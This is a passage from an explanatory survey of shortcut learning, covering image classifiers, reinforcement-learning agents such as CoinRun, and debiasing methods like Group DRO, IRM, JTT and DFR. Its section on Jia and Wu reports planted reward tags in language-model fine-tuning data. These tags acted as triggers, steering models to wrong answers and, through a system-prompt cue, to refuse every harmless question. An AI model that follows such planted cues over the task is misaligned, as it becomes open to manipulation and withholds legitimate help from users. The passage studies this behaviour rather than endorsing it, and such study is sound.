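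The procedure can be run without knowing which half of the image is the shortcut. This seems to count against the view that a shortcut must be identified before it can be corrected. But each round produces a different network, and someone has to choose which to keep. The test that distinguished the networks relied on knowing that the images had two halves. Yunis also reports that the procedure failed on larger networks.

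### Predictivity and availability

Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, which are hard to count for photographs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) instead distinguishes two properties of a feature. **Predictivity** is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. **Availability** is how easily the model can extract the feature from the input.

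Their artificial data let them vary the two separately. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, a shortcut value z_s and a value z_c for the intended, or core, feature. Both values come from normal distributions with variance 1, centred on y·μ_s and y·μ_c. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label, so ρ = 0.9 requires μ ≈ 1.28. The model never sees the two values directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers:

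x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions of length 1, and the α's are scaling factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without changing how well it predicts the label. (Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by passing a feature through random nonlinear layers, which makes it harder to recover.)

Since both features are noisy, even the optimal classifier relies partly on the shortcut. In the experiments, the features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. At that correlation, if the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the optimal classifier gives the shortcut about 40% as much weight as the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore define **shortcut bias** as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

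When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias toward the more available feature was larger in deeper networks, and larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

Linear models showed almost no bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, whereas Puli and colleagues' linear model relied more on the shortcut. The two datasets differ in whether a linear model can memorise exceptions. Puli and colleagues' data had hundreds of noise entries that the model could use to do this. In Hermann and colleagues' data, every input is a combination of just two directions and the classes overlap, so a linear model cannot memorise the exceptions. It can also offset a tenfold increase in a feature's size by giving that feature a tenth of the weight.

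Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α·μ. If the core feature is right 90% of the time (μ ≈ 1.28) and the shortcut 70% (μ ≈ 0.52), the shortcut dominates once its scale α exceeds about 2.4 times that of the core feature. The derivation relies on several simplifications, including very little variation within each class, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

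Size is one source of availability in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape representing the value of one feature. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. This may help explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

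One experiment with Waterbirds images kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, the model's accuracy rose on images where the background matched the bird and fell on images where it didn't. Both effects were much larger than for an optimal classifier. Making the bird bigger, deleting patches of the background or removing its colour all improved accuracy on the mismatched images. Designers can therefore reduce a model's dependence on a known shortcut by making the shortcut harder to extract, without collecting new examples.

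### A tag next to the right answer

Fine-tuning data for language models can contain fields that people added for their own purposes, such as a quality rating or a score from a reward model. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) planted a shortcut in such data to test whether a model would come to rely on this kind of field even if every answer in the data was correct.

Jia and Wu used three openly available models, each with between 7 and 9 billion weights, and 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. In the training questions, "(Reward: 5)" followed the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" followed each of the others. The model had to answer with the correct letter, so answering the question and finding the 5 always led to the same letter. They trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and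 trains small matrices added to them. For the main test, they moved the 5 to a wrong option without changing the question, the options or the correct answer.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the tagged wrong option, after training with "Reward" | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Chose it after training and testing with the nonsense word "Florp" | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Chose it after training on the questions without tags | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |
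| Accuracy with no tag (average over models trained with four different words) | 78% | 78% | 72% |

When tested without tags, these models scored between 1.7 and 8.3 percentage points below the untagged controls, and a developer who saw only that result might reasonably conclude that little was wrong. The same models were almost never right when the tag was on a wrong option. When Jia and Wu placed the 5 on a random option, the models still chose that option at least 99% of the time, and their accuracy fell to between 22% and 26%.

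"Florp" worked as well as "Reward", so developing the dependence did not require any knowledge of rewards. But the wording did matter at test time. A Qwen3 model trained with "Reward" followed a misplaced "points" tag on 96.0% of questions, "Florp" on 80.7%, "Temperature" on 54.7% and "Cost" on 23.3%. It also followed formats that were not in its training, including star ratings (91.3%) and a label reading "Quality: High" (80.0%). Designers could not make such a model safe just by keeping the exact training tag out of its inputs, and they would have trouble predicting which other fields it would respond to.

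#### How reliable the tag has to be

Jia and Wu next varied how often the tag marked the correct option in training, while keeping the training answers correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3 followed a misplaced tag on 5.3% of test questions when the tag had been right half the time in training, and on 94.6% when it had always been right. Its accuracy without a tag fell only from 91.0% to 86.0%. Following a tag that is right half the time still beats guessing among the options, but training penalises the model for following it on the other half of the examples.

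They tested more levels of tag reliability on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they converted to multiple choice. The models' tendency to follow the tag rose steeply as it became more reliable, with the midpoint of the rise at a reliability between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the model. A few exceptions in the training data therefore did not stop the models from depending on the tag.

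Training with more reliable tags also reduced the models' ability much more in mathematics than on the other tasks. When the tag had been right half the time in training, the models answered 81–87% of problems correctly without it. This fell to 62–71% for a tag with 95% reliability and to 32–41% for a perfectly reliable one. Jia and Wu do not offer a causal explanation. The loss may have occurred because a perfect tag made the arithmetic unnecessary during training, but the same argument would apply to CommonsenseQA, where accuracy held up. The two experiments also used different tag formats and training settings.

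#### Attempts to override it

Telling the model to ignore the tag had little effect. When Jia and Wu added this instruction, Qwen3 still chose the tagged wrong option on 291 of 300 questions, compared with 296 without it, and Gemma did so on 100% of questions. They tested only one wording and one training run per model, so a better prompt might work. Including the instruction during training did not help either, but the tag still always marked the right answer in that experiment, so a model could ignore the instruction and still answer correctly.

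The models did not always follow the reward tag. When a wrong option carried the tag and the correct one carried the words "Correct answer", Qwen3 followed the tag only 13.8% of the time. (Jia and Wu had earlier found the opposite, but withdrew that result because they could not reproduce it.) Because this test set one label against another, it does not show that the model would put its own knowledge ahead of a tag.

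A more exploratory test moved the cue from the questions to the system prompt, the text that sets a model's instructions before the user writes anything. During training, this prompt included a promise of a reward of 5 for properly completing the request. At test time, the promised reward was for declining to answer. Qwen3, Gemma and Llama refused all 200 harmless questions, such as what colour the sky is, whereas controls trained without the promise refused none. Anyone able to write the system prompt could have made these models refuse questions they would normally answer.

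#### Preference tuning

Developers also train models on comparisons between answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model, by making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A setting called β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to where it started. Jia and Wu put a perfectly reliable tag in the question, then used the correct letter as the preferred answer and a random wrong letter as the rejected one.

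They could not use the models' written answers here, because the test cut the models off during long passages of reasoning. Instead, they checked which option letter had the highest score as the next piece of text. The tagged wrong letter scored highest on 80.9% of questions with β at 0.05 and on 61.9% with β at 0.1, compared with 99.0% for supervised fine-tuning. With β at 0.5, A scored highest on every question, so the test provided no information. These results suggest that preference tuning can also produce the dependence, but they come from one model and do not show what it would have answered after reasoning.

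#### How far the result goes

The 12–16% in the table comes from control models trained on CommonsenseQA without tags. Jia and Wu also trained Qwen3 only on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses with no tags, and that version followed a misplaced tag on 59.7% of questions. The original model may already have tended to follow such tags, and training on untagged questions may suppress that tendency. Jia and Wu did not measure tag-following in the original models' written answers, so it is unclear how much of the dependence came from training and how much was already there.

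Jia and Wu also tried tagging only a small part of the data. In one run, about 61 of 6,000 training questions had tags, and accuracy with a misplaced tag was around 50% for Qwen3 and 48% for Gemma. Separate models trained without tags scored 67% and 82% on a larger set of test questions. This suggests that a small contaminated subset can matter, although they ran each version only once.

The main finding is better supported, because several of the central results come from repeated training runs. But it still covers only fairly small models that chose between fixed options after training on at most 8,000 examples. Jia and Wu did not test models at the scale of today's leading systems, or reinforcement learning with a learned reward model.

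### Coins at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can determine where an agent goes as well as which label or option it picks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but at test time the researchers placed it at random.

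The trained agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the coin without collecting it. Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but gets little reward because it acts as though it had been trained for something else. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. It also differs from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in the reward function, as in the Tetris example. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but running right and seeking the coin earned exactly the same reward throughout training.

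An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The real agent missed somewhat less often, which suggests that it had learned a little about the coin rather than ignoring it completely.

The researchers also examined what the agent had learned instead. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, so someone who read the critic's estimates correctly could still have wrongly predicted that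 the agent would stay at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and further improvement with larger shares. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere.

This result is much more encouraging than those with tags, where models still depended considerably on the tags even with 5% or 10% exceptions. One possible reason is that CoinRun automatically generates highly varied levels, which makes exceptions hard to memorise. But variety was not enough in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, in which a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese was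 instead scattered over a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large. There does not seem to be a standard amount of exceptions that designers can rely on.

In another maze experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the agent's preference for colour must have come from its inductive bias.

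### From planted cues to natural data

Planted cues provide strong evidence for two causal claims. If moving a tag changes the answer to an otherwise identical question, the tag affects the model's output. If models trained with more reliable tags follow them more often, the training data affect how strongly models depend on the tags. The Alpaca result complicates estimates of how much dependence training added, but the comparison between reliability levels on ARC-Challenge does not need an untrained model as a baseline.

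The method works because the experimenter knows where the cue is and can change it without changing anything else, which is seldom possible with natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the field has no general and rigorous definition of a "feature", and that earlier work used partly artificial images because features are easier to define there. When an image joins a digit to a photograph, for example, the boundary between them is clear. In a photograph of a bird, deleting the background may also remove information about the bird's size or outline, so a fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret.

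Some of the evidence comes from a shortcut that Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun rather than planted. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game to test whether agents cope with new levels, already put the coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues only had to move the coin to reveal the shortcut.

Hermann and colleagues also trained classifiers on photographs of celebrities to predict which faces people had labelled "attractive". Smiling affected the predictions more than its statistical link to the label justified. The researchers chose the sample to control that link, but the photographs themselves were natural. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on four real image datasets relied more on low-frequency content, meaning broad variations in brightness or colour, than on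 fine detail. The pattern was similar across training runs with different random seeds.

None of these experiments can show how common harmful shortcuts are in the data that developers use. They usually involve a single planted cue, often a perfectly reliable one, whereas a natural dataset may contain many weaker, overlapping correlations. Jia and Wu did not measure how often real fine-tuning data contain fields that give away the answer.

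They propose that developers check their own models by listing every field in the input and then testing the model with each one removed, moved to a wrong answer, or applied to every option. This takes little compute compared with training, and it would have caught the dependence in their experiments. But it covers only fields that someone can list and edit. If a model relies on the form of a sentence, the developer has no separate tag to move, and changing the form may also change the meaning.

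## Tests of training objectives meant to remove shortcuts

Methods for removing shortcuts require different information. Some need a group label for every training image. Others need only a record of which environment each example came from, and a few use only ordinary class labels.

Researchers can also use group labels after training, when they choose which model to keep. One method produces many models, depending on the learning rate, the strength of regularisation (anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely) and when training stops. If researchers keep the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, the labels have influenced the result, even if the training objective never used them.

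### Minimising the worst group's loss

**Group distributionally robust optimisation** (Group DRO) replaces ERM's average over all examples with the average loss of the worst group. For a model f and groups g of size n_g, it minimises

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(x), y), with the sum taken over the examples in g

Under Group DRO, the 56 waterbirds on land determine the whole objective whenever their average loss is the highest.

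Training only on the current worst group could be unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g. At each update, it multiplies q_g by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then trains the network on the weighted sum of the group losses. If η is 0.01 and two groups have steady losses of 2.0 and 0.1, the first group's weight grows 6.7-fold relative to the second's over 100 updates.

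Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ERM on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to distinguish blond from dark hair, with gender as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Training settings | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
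|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The new objective achieved nothing on CelebA under standard settings. A network that classifies every training image correctly and confidently has almost no loss in any group, so it comes close to minimising both objectives at once. (Sagawa and colleagues say the same of Waterbirds, although Group DRO gained 16.9 points there.)

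Group DRO worked much better once the networks could no longer fit every training image. When the penalty on large weights was raised from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images, while Group DRO correctly classified 97.5%. Early stopping had a similar effect, but it left Group DRO's average accuracy 0.6 points below ERM's on Waterbirds and 2.8 points below on CelebA.

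The right form of regularisation depended on the task. In MultiNLI, a language model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the shortcut. With early stopping, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% on this task, compared with 66.0% for ERM. A stronger weight penalty did not help.

The model still generalised worse on small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, Group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant the designer tunes. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

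### Balancing the data and retraining one layer

A designer with group labels can also balance the data instead of changing the loss. Subsampling Waterbirds to 56 images per group would keep 224 images and discard the other 95%. Reweighting would keep every image but count each waterbird on land about 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

Balancing data by reweighting can produce a different model than balancing it by subsampling. Puli and colleagues point out that reweighting does not change the max-margin solution, since multiplying an example's loss by 62 does not change the constraint on its margin. Subsampling removes examples along with their constraints, so it can produce a model that depends less on the shortcut, but the smaller dataset makes overfitting more likely.

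Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied balancing to a single layer, in a method called **deep feature reweighting** (DFR). It has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the biased data.
2. Assemble a set with equal numbers of examples from every group, preferably examples the network has not seen.
3. Freeze every layer except the last, and retrain that layer on the balanced set.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that, in the original experiments, DFR achieved results similar to Group DRO's with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set. DFR needs group labels only for the balanced set and any validation images used to choose the model, while Group DRO needs them for all training and validation images.

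### Penalising differences between environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses environment labels instead. The usual version adds a penalty to the loss. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies all the model's outputs, training minimises

Σ over e of [ R_e(f) + λ × (the derivative of R_e(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when making the model uniformly more or less confident would not lower its loss in that environment. The same set of outputs therefore has to suit every environment.

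The earlier two-feature example also shows how the penalty works. Feature X₁ matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while X₂ matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. If a model follows one feature and assigns probability q to every answer, its derivative in each environment is s·(q − p), where s = log(q/(1 − q)) is the size of its output and p is the share of answers it gets right in that environment.

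For X₁, setting q to 75% makes the derivative zero in both environments. For X₂, the best compromise is 85%, which gives derivatives of +0.087 and −0.087 and a total penalty of 0.015λ. The X₂ model still has the lower prediction loss, so the objective favors this shortcut over the X₁ model unless λ exceeds about 19.

IRM can also fail with too few environments. Suppose shortcut A is right 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, shortcut B has the opposite pattern, and their errors are independent. A model that adds A and B behaves identically in both environments, because the two shortcuts agree on the right answer in 72% of examples, agree on the wrong one in 2% and cancel out in the rest. If its confidence is set suitably, this model has no penalty and a lower loss than the model that uses X₁, even though it depends entirely on shortcuts. Exposing this reliance would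 require a third environment in which A and B were both less reliable.

Inferring the environments is possible, but only when the shortcut has the right strength. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, tested this with EIIL, the environment-inference method mentioned earlier, on coloured digits. He varied the share of labels that disagreed with the digit's shape:

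- Above 20%, colour predicted the label better than shape did, and EIIL matched or beat IRM without environment labels.
- Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM.
- Below 10%, shape predicted better than colour. ERM then did well and EIIL failed.

EIIL relies on its first model learning the shortcut, but in the last case that model had probably learned shape instead. This fits the finding in *ZIN* that such methods succeed when their inductive bias happens to suit the task. A designer would need to know which feature predicts better before deciding whether to use EIIL.

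### Training without group or environment labels

**Just Train Twice** (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats a first model's mistakes as likely exceptions to the shortcut and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. The first model has to be fairly weak, because a model that makes no training errors leaves no examples to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained network made no errors on the Waterbirds training images, but with early stopping it got 93% of the worst group's training images wrong.

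Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, offer a theoretical reason why early errors can identify exceptions. Let α be the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. They prove that if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

then, early in training, the expected loss is below log 2 on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and above log 2 on the exceptions. (A model that gives both labels a 50% chance has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.) On Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the condition requires the background to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the bird. The proof covers an idealised kind of very wide network, and Qiu and colleagues' counterexample, in which a network learned parts of both features at once, remains a problem for JTT.

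Fazla and Hashemi use this pattern to choose training data. They train one model to exaggerate the shortcut and another to learn what the first one misses, then score the difficulty of the background and the bird separately from the two models' losses. They use these scores to select informative images both with and without the usual background. They report that training an ordinary ERM model on the selected 10% of Waterbirds, about 480 images, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33% without changing the final model's objective.

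Ordinary log-loss, L(m) = log(1 + e^−m), always falls as the margin m grows. The margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues change this objective so that the loss starts to rise again once the margin passes a certain point. This discourages reliance on a shortcut, because a shortcut would give the examples that fit it larger margins than the exceptions.

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| σ-damping | L(m·(1 − σ(m/T))) |
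| σ-stitching | L(m) up to m = u, then L(2u − m) |
| Log penalty | L(m) + λ·log(1 + m²) |
| Spectral decoupling | L(m) + λ·m² |

Here σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−x), and the designer chooses T, u or λ. Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed earlier for other reasons, has its lowest loss at a margin of about 1.18 when λ is 0.1. For σ-damping, the lowest point is at about 1.28T. (Puli and colleagues give 0.278T, but that is the value after damping.)

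The experiments compared these losses with ERM, JTT and Correct-n-Contrast, which also begins with an ordinary model but trains the second one to represent same-class examples similarly. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over two training runs. The first results are for final models chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, and the second are for models chosen using only class labels.

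| Method | Waterbirds, chosen with group labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| JTT | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0% | 60.0% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| σ-damping | 78.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| σ-stitching | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |
| Log penalty | 78.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% |
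| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |

On Waterbirds, the margin-control losses beat ERM by 5 to 10 points under both selection rules, while JTT beat it by 0.9 to 2.6 points, less than the variation between JTT's two runs. Each pass through Waterbirds took about one minute with the margin-control losses, no longer than with ERM, and six minutes with JTT. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity, the margin-control losses scored 66–68% without any group labels, compared with 61% for ERM and 53% for JTT.

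### What the choice of model contributes

ERM's results vary enough to make the size of any improvement over it uncertain. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7% or 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, depending on when they stopped training, and 70.8% in Puli and colleagues'. The two studies used different optimisers and settings, but Puli and colleagues also tuned ERM's learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and stopping time for worst-group accuracy, which made the test more favourable to ERM. They cite Idrissi and colleagues (2022), who found that ERM performed about as well as JTT once its learning rate and weight decay were tuned.

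Some of this tuning may have the same effect as a new objective. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points between settings, and the best model was trained with a high learning rate and strong weight decay. Its loss was about 0.4 both on examples that fit the shortcut and on those that didn't. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings kept the margins from growing, much as margin control does.

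Choosing the final model without group labels lowered ERM's CelebA result by 15.3 points. JTT's result fell by 21.9 points, which put it below ERM. The margin-control losses also dropped by between 4 and 11 points but kept a clear advantage.

The much smaller losses on Waterbirds may be misleading, because its validation set is balanced across the two backgrounds. If Puli and colleagues used that set unchanged, a model that relied on the background would have had poor validation accuracy even without group labels. But someone had to know about the background to balance the set.

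### Comparing methods on equal terms

A paper that proposes a method typically compares it with a few alternatives, using its own datasets, networks and tuning rules. Independent benchmarks are meant to remove these differences. Delzer and Bender cite several with mixed results, where ERM sometimes matched or outperformed the specialised methods. These benchmarks include DomainBed, a standard suite introduced by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz for testing models in new environments, and *Change is Hard*, a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues.

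Delzer and Bender's own comparison asks what happens when data are scarce. They used five image datasets:

- *Squares*: artificial images in which the brightness of a small square is the intended feature and background brightness is the shortcut.
- *CelebA Smiling*: faces with a watermark whose opacity predicts smiling.
- *CelebA Blond*: hair colour, with gender as the shortcut.
- *Camelyon17*: tissue images in which the colour cast of a hospital's equipment predicts cancer.
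- *Follicles*: ovarian follicles whose size predicts their stage of growth.

They made two biased versions of each of the first four datasets and used Follicles unchanged. Each biased version had 800 training and 200 validation images, and its smallest groups had only 8 training and 2 validation images.

Delzer and Bender trained one network on each of the nine datasets with ERM, starting from random weights, and then applied every correction method to those networks. Besides Group DRO and DFR, they tested three methods that draw on techniques for explaining a model's decisions. P-ClArC estimates which direction in the network's internal representation corresponds to the shortcut and removes that component. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that component.

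The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the edit also changed the correct answer. If it did not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label, which provides new examples where the shortcut fails.

The table shows each method's average gain, in percentage points, over the nine uncorrected networks. The gains are calculated from Delzer and Bender's results with true group labels. Mean group accuracy weights the four groups equally.

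| Method | Gain in mean group accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 4.2 | 13.6 |
| Group DRO | 6.6 | 26.1 |
| P-ClArC | 10.6 | 25.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 14.3 | 38.3 |
| CFKD | 19.4 | 41.2 |

The results behind these averages varied widely between datasets. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3% on one version of Squares, but lowered it from 7.3% to 4.8% on one version of CelebA Smiling. CFKD had the best mean group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but did not improve it on one version of Camelyon17.

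CFKD does not need group labels, but its teacher has to recognise the intended feature. In these experiments, a model trained for the task on balanced data served as the teacher, in place of a human expert. CFKD therefore had access to information the other methods lacked. Bender also helped to invent CFKD, so this test of it is not independent.

The tests also put Group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage. Researchers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, but here it was applied to networks that had mostly already fitted their training images. Sagawa and colleagues had found it least useful in that situation. DFR's balanced set had to be drawn from images already used in training, and it contained only 32 images on every dataset except Follicles. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly before retraining, so there were almost no errors left to learn from.

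#### Choosing a model with two images

Delzer and Bender chose the final models, except for CFKD's, by mean group accuracy on the validation images. When a group has only two validation images, one more correct prediction in that group raises mean group accuracy by 12.5 points, which is more than the average test gain from DFR, Group DRO or P-ClArC. Chance can therefore determine which candidate model is chosen.

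Choosing settings by validation accuracy may miss the ones that work best on test data. When P-ClArC was applied to one version of CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the correction at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it at layer 6. On Follicles, the chosen model had a mean group accuracy of 76.6%, and changing one setting would have given 81.1%. Tuning a method with more settings, such as RR-ClArC, creates more chances of selecting a model that does well on the validation images by accident.

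Delzer and Bender also repeated the tests without true group labels. They used SpRAy, a technique that maps which parts of each image influenced the network and then clusters the maps. They hoped that images where the network relied on the shortcut would form a separate cluster. SpRAy worked well on Squares but failed to separate men from women in CelebA Blond. In one small CelebA Smiling group, only 20% of the labels were correct. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC lowered the Follicles network's mean group accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%.

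The comparison covers only one small network architecture and two-class image tasks, and it does not include IRM, JTT or margin control. It is good evidence that several leading methods become unreliable when exceptions to the shortcut are scarce, but it does not support a general ranking of methods.

### Features the network has learned but underuses

A network that misclassifies waterbirds in forests may never have learned to recognise waterbirds properly, or it may have learned to but give too much weight to the background. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) can distinguish these cases by retraining only the last layer. If this restores accuracy on new images, the earlier layers must already have represented the intended feature.

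Results from Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a network trained with ERM often learns the intended feature even when its predictions rely on a shortcut, and Qiu and colleagues found the same in their artificial tasks. This weakens the argument that ERM's average loss prevents a network from learning the intended feature. It also makes correction easier, because the designer can keep most of the network and needs group labels for only a small part of the data.

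Delzer and Bender's weaker results for DFR are inconclusive. On one version of Squares, DFR raised worst-group accuracy only from 1.8% to 4.8%, but the network had already memorised the images used for retraining, which makes this a poor test of what it represents. On Follicles, the network initially classified 81.6% of the 372 images in the balanced set correctly, which left errors for retraining to correct. DFR then raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method. Delzer and Bender also trained their networks from scratch on a few hundred images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' networks had already learned from other images.

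### Whether the objective or the labels deserve the credit

With early stopping on Waterbirds, ERM scored 6.7% on the worst group and Group DRO scored 86.0%, using the same network and images. Supporters of new objectives can cite this as evidence that a suitable objective can largely correct a shortcut once the designer has identified it.

But Group DRO had group labels and ERM did not, so the two methods differed in both their objectives and the information they used. DFR achieved similar results with an ordinary loss on balanced data, which suggests that the labels mattered more than the particular formula. JTT trains without group labels, but on CelebA it did worse than ERM when the final model was also chosen without them.

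The sceptical reading is therefore more convincing for Group DRO and JTT than for margin control, which beat ERM on three datasets when both had the same information. That result is the best evidence here that the objective matters in its own right. However, the inventors of the margin control losses ran the tests themselves, with two runs per method, and the losses suit only tasks in which the intended feature fits every label.

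### Repairing one shortcut among several

All the worst-group results above depend on which groups the researchers chose. While clustering the Camelyon17 images, Delzer and Bender found a shortcut they had not planted, a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. Balancing the data by hospital or gender would not necessarily remove these correlations, and measuring accuracy on those groups might not reveal them.

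A repair could increase a network's reliance on an unnamed shortcut if the network replaces one easy feature with another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that suppressing one shortcut increased reliance on another. A repair can also move errors from one known group to another. When Delzer and Bender used DFR with SpRAy's labels on one version of Squares, a group that had been common in training ended up with the lowest accuracy.

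A designer who identifies every shortcut can define groups for all their combinations, but the groups quickly become very small. Two labels and one binary shortcut give four groups, and five binary shortcuts give 64. If Waterbirds had a second, independent shortcut that was also right 95% of the time, only about three of its 56 waterbirds on land would be exceptions to both.

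## Comparisons of architectures and model scale

An architecture that made shortcuts hard to extract could reduce a model's dependence on them even if the training data contained hardly any exceptions.

A network's architecture determines what the network can compute easily, which affects the features available to it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is fully connected, like the network that learned the locations of the stars and moons. The small filters of a convolutional neural network (CNN) make local patterns such as fur easy to detect, but the network needs several layers to assemble a pattern that spans the whole image. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square pieces and uses attention to combine information from any of them. It usually receives positional encodings, which indicate where each piece came from.

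To measure how much architecture matters, researchers train different networks on the same data. They also need to train the same network on different data for comparison. A ten-point difference between architectures is important if changing the data moves the result by two points, but not if it moves the result by fifty.

### Texture and shape

If CNNs find local patterns easiest, they should tend to recognise objects by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which texture and shape suggested different answers, such as a cat with elephant skin. Their 1,280 cue-conflict images covered 16 object categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked a category, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,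 classified the same images.

**Shape bias** is the share of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

| Who or what classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The four CNNs differ in shape bias by up to 26 points, so architecture may have some effect. But when Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues kept ResNet-50 and changed its training images, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the object's shape mostly intact and made its texture useless for predicting the label.

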